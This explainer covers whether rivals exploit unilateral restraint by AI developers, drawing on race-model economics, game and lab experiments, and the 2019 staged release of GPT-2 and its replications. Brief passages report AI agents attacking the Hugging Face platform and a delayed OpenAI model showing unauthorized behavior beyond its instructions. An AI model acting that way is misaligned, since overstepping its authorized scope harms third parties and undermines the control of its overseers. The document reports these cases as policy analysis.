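# Unilateral restraint by AI developers and whether rivals exploited it

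## What it means for an AI developer to hold back, and what would count as exploitation

AI developers are companies and laboratories that train artificial intelligence models and offer them to the public, businesses or governments. Several have withheld a finished model, postponed a training run or turned away a customer, although no agreement obliged their competitors to do the same. Whether competitors take advantage of such restraint matters most for frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google.

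A common view is that rivals would take advantage of a developer that held back. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), a post that an AI company sponsored, the blogger Nicholas Decker wrote that if the leading companies paused, "the trailing companies would catch up" and companies would adopt riskier strategies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds a milder version of this view. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that a company slowing down alone would sacrifice some.

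In November 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander argued against "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the idea that people who think AI companies are reckless should stop work at once and warn the world. Alexander wanted the more careful companies to build up a lead and use it to work on safety before rivals caught up. Vitalik Buterin replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that in practice this is the same plan as that of people who simply want to win. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defended a middle course, in which a company pauses and resumes training if nobody follows. Irving conceded in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about how its rivals had responded. All of these positions depend partly on what rivals do, and they can be checked against cases going back to 2019.

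### Forms of restraint

Unilateral restraint means that a developer forgoes or delays training, release, disclosure or a sale without an agreement binding its rivals. American antitrust law makes a similar distinction. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) says that a lab that pauses "on a truly voluntary basis", with no express or implied agreement, probably does not meet the legal test for a conspiracy, but that a coordinated pause may raise antitrust concerns.

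A pause is still unilateral if a company makes it under public pressure or invites others to join. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, as Siddiqui reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). A company that pauses before any rival agrees is still acting alone. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026, is harder to classify. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but it carries no penalties and does not address the pace of development, as Gan noted in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). A signatory that slows its training therefore has no assurance that the others will do the same.

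A developer can hold back as early as training, by declining to start a run or by starting it later. It can also finish a model and keep it for internal use, or release it with limited access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range of access levels. Outsiders cannot use fully closed models, such as Google's Flamingo, at all. They can reach some other models only through a particular application or through an API, an interface for sending requests from other software. Open-weight models are at the open end of the range. Anyone can download their weights, which are the trained parameters, and run the models on their own computers. A developer may offer wide access to a model and still keep its weights and training methods private.

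In a staged release, the developer publishes a model in steps and uses the intervals to watch for misuse and study possible harms, as Solaiman explained in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). This plan can fail if the model leaks. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened. A developer can also sell a model generally but refuse a particular customer or use, such as a military contract.

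Each form of restraint gives rivals a different opening. A developer that does not train a model forgoes capability, so its rivals can catch up. A developer that trains a model without releasing it can still use it for research but leaves the market open to rivals. A developer that refuses a contract leaves a specific sum of money for someone else to collect. Unlike the other forms, withholding methods makes imitation harder, because rivals have less to copy than they would after full publication.

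### Why the motive matters

A developer may hold back for safety, to protect its reputation, to keep a commercial secret, or because its product does not work well enough yet. The prediction that rivals exploit restraint concerns a developer that gives up something of value. If the product was not ready, there was no release to give up, and a rival that reached the market first may have had a better product or lower standards. If the aim was secrecy, holding back was itself a way of competing. A company that withholds a model to protect its reputation does give something up, but it expects customers' trust to make up for some of the loss, so only the net loss counts.

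In practice, developers hold back for mixed motives. When OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorized behavior, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). A model that exceeds its instructions is both a safety problem and a poor product. Earlier that month, while Altman was discussing a pause on safety grounds, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro tier because it was short of computing capacity, Siddiqui reported.

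Outside observers have offered less flattering explanations. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, noted in August that Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back without any formal agreement. He suggested that the labs might be trying to shut out competitors, cutting their spending before going public, or running out of computing capacity, or that they might be genuinely afraid of what they were building. Critics cited in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) worried that a slowdown among the largest companies would entrench them just as others were trying to catch up. In that case, the companies that slow down would gain at the expense of the rest, which is the opposite of the usual prediction.

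It is also possible to be too suspicious of apparent restraint. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) reviewed technologies that governments and companies delayed or left unbuilt, from radiological weapons to nuclear-powered aircraft. Later observers easily conclude that such a technology was never viable and that everyone would have raced to build it if it had been. Maas found that in a few cases the decision does seem to have come from treaty commitments, public pressure or real concern about risk.

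### Four outcomes that can come apart

Exploitation means that a rival gains something because another developer held back, and would not otherwise have gained it, or not as soon. The gain can take four forms:

- A rival releases first. This is the easiest outcome to observe, and the rival need do nothing except carry on with its plans.
- A rival reaches the capability sooner than it would have, for instance because it earned more revenue in the meantime and spent it on computing. A narrower gap is not enough to show this. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of two countries, even a slowdown that preserves the leader's lead shortens the time the follower later needs to catch up, and the follower need not have sped up at all.
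- A rival takes users, staff or contracts. Staff may also move the other way. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice.
- A rival lowers its own safeguards, by testing less or by dropping a restriction that it would have kept. For public safety this matters more than who sells more subscriptions. Rivals might also respond with more caution: in Gan's model they slow down part of the way when one lab does.

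Suppose developer A could release a model in January but holds it until June, and developer B had always planned to release a comparable model in April. B now releases two months before A instead of three months after, and it may pick up customers in April and May who would otherwise have gone to A. But B has not trained its model any sooner or changed its safeguards. If B had instead heard about A's delay, cut two months of testing and released in February to win those customers, A's restraint would have made B's model less safe.

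### Why "afterwards" does not show "because"

In the example, B's original plan is known, but outsiders rarely know a real company's plans. Without that knowledge, a rival's advance after a period of restraint is weak evidence that the restraint caused it, because the rival may already have been working towards it. The leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to twelve months, by Amodei's estimate in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). With gaps that small, a rival will probably release a comparable model soon after any pause, whether or not the pause helped it.

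Better evidence would show that the rival changed its plans, such as by bringing a launch forward, dropping a test, or making a bid only after the other company withdrew. The rival would also need to have known about the restraint to respond to it, although it could benefit without knowing.

If the developer had not held back, its release would have shown rivals what is possible and given them a model to study and beat. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Restraint may therefore slow rivals in one way while giving them an opening in another, and the net effect is hard to know from outside.

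The same difficulty arises when a rival becomes cautious. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for concern: an incident in which the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. The following month, Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. If several companies slow down after an event like that, shared alarm may explain it better than one company's example.

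Maas cautioned that any survey of technological restraint is probably an undercount, because it can include only publicly documented cases. People remember new weapons better than unbuilt ones, although states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they undertook or considered. If an AI lab quietly shelves a model, the public likewise won't know unless someone discloses it.

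Looking only at known cases of restraint could make exploitation seem either more or less common than it is. Rivals cannot deliberately exploit a decision they never heard about, so exploitation may be more common among known cases than among all cases. But a company may be more willing to announce restraint when its position is so strong that rivals can gain little from it, which would have the opposite effect.

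Much of the evidence of what developers lose by holding back comes from the labs. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead". He also described the company's delay of at least six weeks to pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model as "substantial". Both statements may well be accurate, but Anthropic benefits if people believe them. Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei first called for a slowdown that September. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the delay. Investors do not seem to have expected a serious commercial loss, although one day's trading in a newly listed stock is weak evidence. Rivals' accounts warrant similar caution, because a company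 that profited from another's restraint has little reason to say so.

### The episodes and the questions to ask of them

The main episodes are OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 (2019), Google's decision not to release LaMDA (2021–22), Anthropic's decision not to release Claude (2022), limited access to Claude Mythos (from April 2026) and the training pauses and delays at OpenAI and Anthropic (from August 2026), alongside refusals of military and face-recognition work in various years. Comparing them requires the same information about each:

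- What did the developer withhold, for how long, and why? Where it gave several reasons, which of them would have been enough on its own?
- What did rivals know at the time? They may have known that a model existed without knowing how it worked, or known nothing.
- What did they do, and when? It matters especially whether their own work had begun before the other developer held back.
- What did the restrained developer lose in users, revenue, staff or capability lead, and does anyone besides the developer report the loss?
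- What did it conclude? OpenAI came to favor releasing successive models early, and Anthropic came to believe that a careful company does most good by succeeding commercially and leading others to copy it.

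## What race models predict when one developer slows down

A race model is a formal model in which developers trade safety against speed and the first to finish takes most of the prize. Economists began building the basic tools in the late 1970s to study companies competing for patents, and Gan's model of frontier AI builds on that work. The common view is that rivals take advantage of restraint, and race models are useful mainly because they specify when rivals would do so. In some models a rival exploits every slowdown, while in others it has no reason to, or it slows down as well.

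### A race decided by capability minus safety

Most later work on the subject refers back to *Racing to the Precipice*, a short report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

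A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, the first team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

For example, two teams might have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, each knowing the other's. If the leader sets its safety level *s* at 0.5, its score is 0.2, and the rival can win with any safety level below 0.3. If the leader sets *s* just under 0.2, its score is just over 0.5. It is then certain to win, even if the rival takes no precautions, but the risk of disaster is just over 80%.

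The leader does not always have to choose such a low level of safety, because a reckless win may not be worth much to the rival. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader chooses *s* = 0.4. If the rival does not compete, the leader succeeds with probability 0.4, and the rival values that success at 0.5, so the rival's expected payoff is 0.2. To win, the rival would have to choose a level of safety below 0.2, which would also make its expected payoff less than 0.2, so it gains nothing by competing. In general, the leader can choose any level of safety up to the capability gap divided by enmity without giving the rival a reason to compete. With the gap of 0.2 in this example, the limit is 0.4 when enmity is 0.5, and 0.2 when enmity is 1.

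Armstrong and colleagues solve for the Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. Their rules also show what happens if the leader is more careful than it would be in equilibrium. If enmity stays at 0.5 and the leader raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.5, standing aside is worth 0.25 to the rival, while winning with a safety level just under 0.3 is worth nearly 0.3. The rival therefore chooses to compete and wins, so the leader's added caution raises the risk of disaster from 60% to just over 70%.

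The same step has a different effect when enmity is 1. The leader can then sustain a safety level of only 0.2, and the risk starts higher, at 80%. If the leader holds at 0.5 instead, the rival again wins with just under 0.3, but the risk falls to just over 70% because the rival no longer has to abandon nearly all precautions to win. Even in this very simple model, then, a rival can exploit restraint without making the outcome more dangerous.

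That relatively mild result depends on having only one rival. If there were a third team, also with a capability of 0.5, the two followers would undercut each other until neither took any precautions. The leading AI companies each have several close rivals, so their position is closer to this case. According to Gan, Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors showed in 2026 that dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed.

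### What rivals know about one another

The model's most surprising result concerns information. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means skill matters more than risk-taking. There are three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. With enmity at 1 and µ at 2, the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

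| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing has to choose its precautions for an average situation. Cutting safety slightly makes it a little more likely to win, but adds risk in all the cases where it would have won anyway. With two teams, it would have won half the time, and at these values the added risk is enough to keep both teams at complete safety. With five teams, it would have won only a fifth of the time, so the added risk deters it less, and every team settles at *s* = 0.4.

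A team that knows it has a close rival, on the other hand, knows a small cut in safety may decide the race. But a leader that learns it is far ahead has no need to cut safety at all. This is why knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity is low and risk-taking matters a lot.

This creates a trade-off for a company that holds back, because announcing that it has withheld a powerful model also tells rivals how capable its models are. A rival might learn that it is closer or further behind than it thought. However, the race model doesn't cover a rival that sees the restraint itself and responds to it, because each team chooses its safety level only once.

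### When everyone fears the same disaster

Newer models let firms watch one another and react. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh suppose that two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Each advance by the leading firm adds to the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Stopping ends that risk, and the firms keep earning from what they have already built.

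At each point, a firm compares the percentage gain in profits from a little more development with the risk of disaster during that development. Early on, the gain outweighs the risk, so the firm continues whatever its rival does. A firm that stops during this phase gives its rival an advantage, and the rival continues until the risk outweighs its own gain. Later, the risk outweighs the gain even for a firm whose rival has already stopped. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither continues past this point, because each knows that if it stops, the other will too.

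Competition still leads firms to develop further before stopping. In one of the paper's examples, the firms may continue for up to about 3.5 units of development if customers favor whichever firm is ahead, compared with about 1.0 if the firms split the market evenly regardless of who leads.

The result also depends on how quickly each firm learns that its rival has stopped. If the delay is long, both may race forever, and disaster is then certain. If the news arrives faster but is still imperfect, each firm prefers to stop second and waits for confirmation that the other has stopped. If each firm thinks it fairly likely that its rival would never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

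*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. The two results differ over whether one company's decision to stop can lead another to stop. If a company expects its rival to continue regardless, it cannot avoid the danger by holding back, so the size of the disaster gives it no reason to wait, and all it can still gain is being first. If it expects its rival to stop too, a larger disaster makes stopping more attractive.

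Real pauses have usually been temporary, and Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) represents them more closely by allowing each of two firms to speed up, slow down, pause and resume as it likes. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, slower than the fastest possible development of capabilities. The risk is zero while the most advanced AI model stays within what safety research can handle, and it grows as the model moves further beyond that. The firms can avoid all risk by "pacing", or advancing together at the speed of safety research.

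Whether they do so depends on an "effective hazard", a single number for the danger of racing. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), a firm does better by racing, and pacing cannot last. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, racing cannot last, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between the two limits, either pattern can persist, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

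In the paper's example, α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Both firms would prefer pacing to racing. But if the leader slows down until its rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, the leader's payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The loss is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to keep the leader from slowing down if it expects that response.

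In both patterns, the follower races until it catches up. The patterns differ only in what it does next, so a rival that closes the gap during another company's pause has not yet shown whether it intends to exploit the pause or join it. Short pauses are hard to interpret because they may end before the rival has to choose.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain in this model. If firms can see a rival's new capabilities only when the rival deploys them, a firm that secretly breaks away can race for the length of the delay before the other responds. With *g* = 0.5 and a six-month delay, it would build a lead worth three months of full-speed development. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from revealing internal progress, for instance to an external evaluator working inside the company.

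This need not contradict the earlier finding that information raises the danger, because the two models concern different kinds of information. In the 2013 model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then make a single choice. In the 2026 model, firms learn what their rivals are doing and can punish a departure from pacing. A company's disclosure could have both effects at once.

### When a rival has little to gain

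Even without a common disaster to fear, a company may see no point in exploiting another's restraint. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, name five conditions that make cooperation on safety more likely. Three are that companies trust one another to cooperate, that they all benefit a good deal if everyone is careful, and that they all lose a good deal if no one is. The two that bear most directly on exploitation are "low exposure", which means that a company loses little by being careful when others are not, and "low advantage", which means that it gains little by being careless when others are careful.

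These conditions vary by form of restraint. Exposure and advantage are both high when a company turns down a large contract, but may be low when it delays a model by a few weeks and customers rarely switch. The paper also suggests that people in the field sometimes misjudge their situation by focusing too much on relative gains or overestimating how much their interests conflict. If so, companies might race when the actual payoffs give them no reason to.

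A rival's response also depends on how far behind it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that must decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned to limit its risks. If the competitors are moderately rather than highly hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. This implies that, in these cases, a distant rival will not rush out a dangerous product just because the leader has paused. But a long pause helps the rival catch up, and it may then be willing to deploy.

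The case for racing often rests on a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that one side's decision to race makes the other more likely to race too. By the same reasoning, slowing down could make a rival less eager to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Both works concern rivalry over the most advanced systems imaginable, where the shared danger is greatest, so they give less reason to expect restraint from a company deciding whether to launch a chatbot a month early.

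### Publication and the unilateralist's curse

Unlike winning a race, publishing a model's weights can make everyone else's restraint irrelevant, because others can copy the weights and the publisher cannot reliably recall them. This leads to the unilateralist's curse, in which several groups can each take an irreversible step alone, and one of them is likely to take it even if most think it unwise.

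Suppose that ten groups could each release a similar model, and that each independently has a 10% chance of deciding to do so. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so there is a 65% chance that someone releases. With twenty groups, that chance is 88%. If one of the ten commits to never releasing, the chance of a release falls only from 65% to 61%. To bring it down to 10%, each of the ten groups would need a chance of about 1%.

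The group that releases is also likely to be the one that most underestimated the harm or most overestimated the benefit. Even if ten groups all study the question in good faith and are right on average, the most optimistic of them decides the outcome.

The calculation assumes that the groups decide independently. If they always reached the same conclusion, the chance of a release would be 10% regardless of the number of groups. Real groups are somewhere in between, because they read the same research but have different values and commercial interests. A public explanation of why one developer held back might bring their decisions closer together.

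A group that would have released its model anyway is not exploiting anyone's restraint. The unilateralist's curse predicts only that restraint will fail to keep a model out of circulation. A developer that holds back can still gain time, and how much depends on how long the others need to build something similar.

### Evidence from games and experiments

In the models, companies calculate their interests correctly. Researchers have also tested how people behave in simulated races, including in role-play. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which players act as governments and AI companies trying to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours.

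Technology companies in the game generally raced one another. They emphasized safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Companies usually cooperated only when governments intervened, by partnering with them or nationalizing them. Even when players had agreed to slow down, they struggled to trust one another, and deception was common. Players very often stole model weights or research secrets, so rivals could obtain a model that a team had never released.

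These findings are suggestive at best. They rest on the recollections of the three lead facilitators, which an independent party gathered in a structured exercise, rather than on a count of what players did in each game. The designers also built the game around a race and wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so the players' racing is weak evidence that companies would race. Agreements proved fragile even among people who had come to learn about the dangers, which is more informative.

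A controlled experiment that gives firmer numbers builds on an evolutionary model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Developers in the model need a set number of steps to reach supremacy in some field. Those who choose Safe give up some payoff and move at normal speed, while those who choose Unsafe give up nothing and move faster but run a personal risk. In models of this kind, successful strategies spread by imitation, so no one needs to calculate an equilibrium.

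In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play such a race online. They paired participants at random and asked each to act for a company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

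The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

The opponent's previous choice was a better guide. In an exploratory analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. Players thus tended to match their opponent's restraint or recklessness. But the estimate is not very stable. In the preregistered statistical model, which gives each pair its own baseline, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Some pairs may have been more reckless than others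 throughout, which would have inflated the first estimate.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often mainly when both sides had just played Safe, and that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were further ahead chose it more often. This is too little evidence to conclude that companies that fall behind generally cut their safeguards.

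The payoffs also strongly favored exploitation. Against an opponent who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe round was enough to win. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90%, that round carried a 10% chance of a setback, but the player could still expect to earn about 99 units, compared with 59 if both stayed Safe throughout. Only the player who caused a setback suffered from it, whereas the danger in the models of pacing falls on everyone. The stakes were a few pounds and there were no customers, regulators or reputations, so the experiment is better evidence of how people reciprocate than of how often AI companies would race.

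Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, the models' average rate of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. They also tested whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Simulated races between language models are therefore poor evidence of what real developers would do.

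At the main setting that Pham and colleagues report, the evolutionary model predicts that players will choose Unsafe 99% of the time when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% when it is 60% and 2% when it is 90%. People chose Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time at those risk levels, with no similar drop at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han came closer to the human data by assuming that people respond less strongly to payoffs and experiment more at random. The models are probably better at identifying which conditions matter than at predicting how sharply behavior changes in response to them.

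### Predictions that the episodes can test

Taken together, the models and experiments suggest five predictions:

1. When rivals are close behind a developer that holds back, at least one of them changes its plans to use the opening, for example by bringing forward a launch. A developer with a wide lead loses little. A rival that launches on its existing schedule does not count as support.
2. Rivals lower their own safeguards after another developer holds back, or make their safety promises depend on what competitors do. The effect is strongest when several companies are nearly level.
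3. Another group soon publishes a model comparable to the one withheld, and the delay shrinks as more groups become capable of building one. This happens whether or not anyone sets out to exploit the restraint.
4. Rivals hold back too when they believe that the danger threatens all of them and can see that the first company has really slowed down. They may catch up before they do so. If the danger seems remote or the best models are secret, they carry on.
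5. When a developer refuses a contract, a competitor takes it quickly, because the competitor gains the full sum and usually needs no new capability to do the work.

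## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in a text, but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. Machine learning researchers generally expected one another to publish openly, and CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, wrote that the way OpenAI released GPT-2 was what "really caused a firestorm". Over the next nine months, OpenAI published four versions of increasing size, while other groups tried to build the model themselves.

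### What OpenAI withheld

The full GPT-2 model had about 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses that worried the company, including misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam. OpenAI published a technical paper and a version with 124 million parameters, about 8% of the full size, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset.

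OpenAI reported that users needed a few tries to get a good sample from GPT-2, and that only about half the samples were reasonable even on familiar topics such as Brexit.

OpenAI did not expect to keep the technology out of circulation. It acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the model and publish the result, but hoped to limit how many organizations could do so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the implications. A fair test of the policy is therefore how much time it gained and how people used it. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it publicly in six months. The announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which became associated with GPT-2.

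GPT-2 was a research result rather than a product, so OpenAI gave up no sales by withholding it. But the company risked losing some scientific influence, because researchers tend to build on models they can download.

### Four releases in nine months

In May, OpenAI adopted a staged release and published a version with 355 million parameters. It judged that this version was riskier than the first but much less risky than the full model, and that many others could already train something similar. It also considered how easily people could produce coherent text with each version, how soon others might publish a replica, what misuse it had seen, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses.

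OpenAI shared the two larger versions privately with partners in AI and security research. It also published a large collection of text generated by all four versions, so that outsiders could study how to detect machine-written text.

In August, OpenAI released a version with 774 million parameters, half the full size. By then it had agreements with four research institutions. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use it, and the University of Oregon examined bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether the text was still detectable after fine-tuning (further training on specialized material). OpenAI released the full model in November.

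| 2019 | OpenAI | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| February | Announces GPT-2 and publishes the 124M version | |
| May | Publishes the 355M version | Hugging Face decides not to release a large GPT-2 model; a University of Washington team announces Grover |
| June | | Connor Leahy announces a full-size replica and then decides not to release it |
| August | Publishes the 774M version | AI21 Labs publishes only a small version of its model; NVIDIA trains a model with 8.3 billion parameters; a Brown University team publishes a full-size replica |
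| September | | Salesforce publishes a model with 1.63 billion parameters |
| November | Publishes the full 1.5B version | |

### What OpenAI and its partners learned between releases

OpenAI reported in August that the Cornell researchers had found that 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the result does not show how convincing the model's text was without human selection.

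A later Cornell survey rated the credibility of the 355M version at 6.07 on a ten-point scale, the 774M version at 6.72 and the full model at 6.91. OpenAI said in November that the small gain over the 774M version made it more inclined to release the full model. The scores also suggest that withholding the full model after August did little to protect readers, because a version that was nearly as convincing was already public. But the survey measured only whether people found articles credible, and a disinformation campaign also needs accounts, an audience and a consistent message.

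By August 2019, OpenAI had found no malicious uses of GPT-2 but several beneficial ones, such as code completion and grammar help, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). In November it still reported "no strong evidence of misuse", although it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing.

This finding is hard to interpret because only the smaller versions were public until late August, so the absence of misuse might mean that the fear was exaggerated or that the precaution had worked. The following weeks were a slightly better test, because anyone could by then download a full-size replica. But a few weeks is a short period, and a successful spammer would have had no reason to tell OpenAI, which acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time,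 revisited the decision in a 2024 essay. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, highlighted Clark's point that a forecast can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

The Middlebury team fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and produced models that could generate propaganda for each ideology. This showed that misuse was possible, but not that extremists wanted such a tool or would find it better than writing propaganda themselves.

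OpenAI's detector identified about 95% of the text that the full model generated, which the company considered too inaccurate to use alone. For example, if a website received a million articles written by people and 10,000 written by machines, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both would catch 9,500 of the machine-written articles. But it would also flag 50,000 written by people, so about five in six of its flags would be wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, the low end of what OpenAI thought necessary, it would wrongly flag only 1,000.

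### The groups that followed OpenAI's example

Several groups that built similar models also held back their largest versions. The clearest case is Grover, a model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI that generates and detects fake news. Its developers published the code and the smaller versions but gave the largest only to researchers who applied and passed a check. More than 30 teams had received it by the summer. Rowan Zellers, who led the work, wrote in *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, that OpenAI's staged release had partly inspired this decision.

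Hugging Face, which had built a conversational program on GPT-2, also decided against releasing a large version. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, noting that this matched the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. AI21's decision is weaker evidence of imitation than Zellers's statement, because a start-up may also have commercial reasons to keep its best model private.

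In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, nearly released a full-size replica of GPT-2, which would have ended the experiment. He had spent about 200 hours and €600–800 building it, using computing that Google gave him free through a research program. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he said he would publish it on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. After discussions with other researchers, he decided to withhold it.

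Leahy's model turned out to be much worse than the original. In an *Addendum*, he compared the two on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. GPT-2 scored 18.67 on one standard test and 8.63 on another, while his model scored 43.79 and 109.47. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, and he described his decision to withhold it as mostly symbolic, a signal of good faith for the day when someone succeeded in replicating GPT-2. He therefore gave up little by withholding it. However, when he announced that he would publish the model, he still believed it was as good as the original, and he was open to being persuaded not to release it.

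By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size model. It concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". Some of the difficulties were practical, since OpenAI did not always know whom to contact at another organization and the conversations involved speaking candidly about private systems. Its conclusion was reasonable at the time, but nothing enforced the coordination, which depended on every capable group making the same choice.

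### The replica from Brown University

OpenAI's attempt to withhold the full GPT-2 model soon failed. PromptRiskDB, a catalog of AI security incidents, dates a successful replication at Brown University to August 22, just over six months after OpenAI's announcement. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students with no experience in language modeling, led the work, and their team published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

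Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that training the model required about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google gave them free through the same program that had helped Leahy. They reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets, although their training text was somewhat different. OpenAI had published few details of how it cleaned its dataset, and the team tried unsuccessfully to reach the GPT-2 researchers with technical questions.

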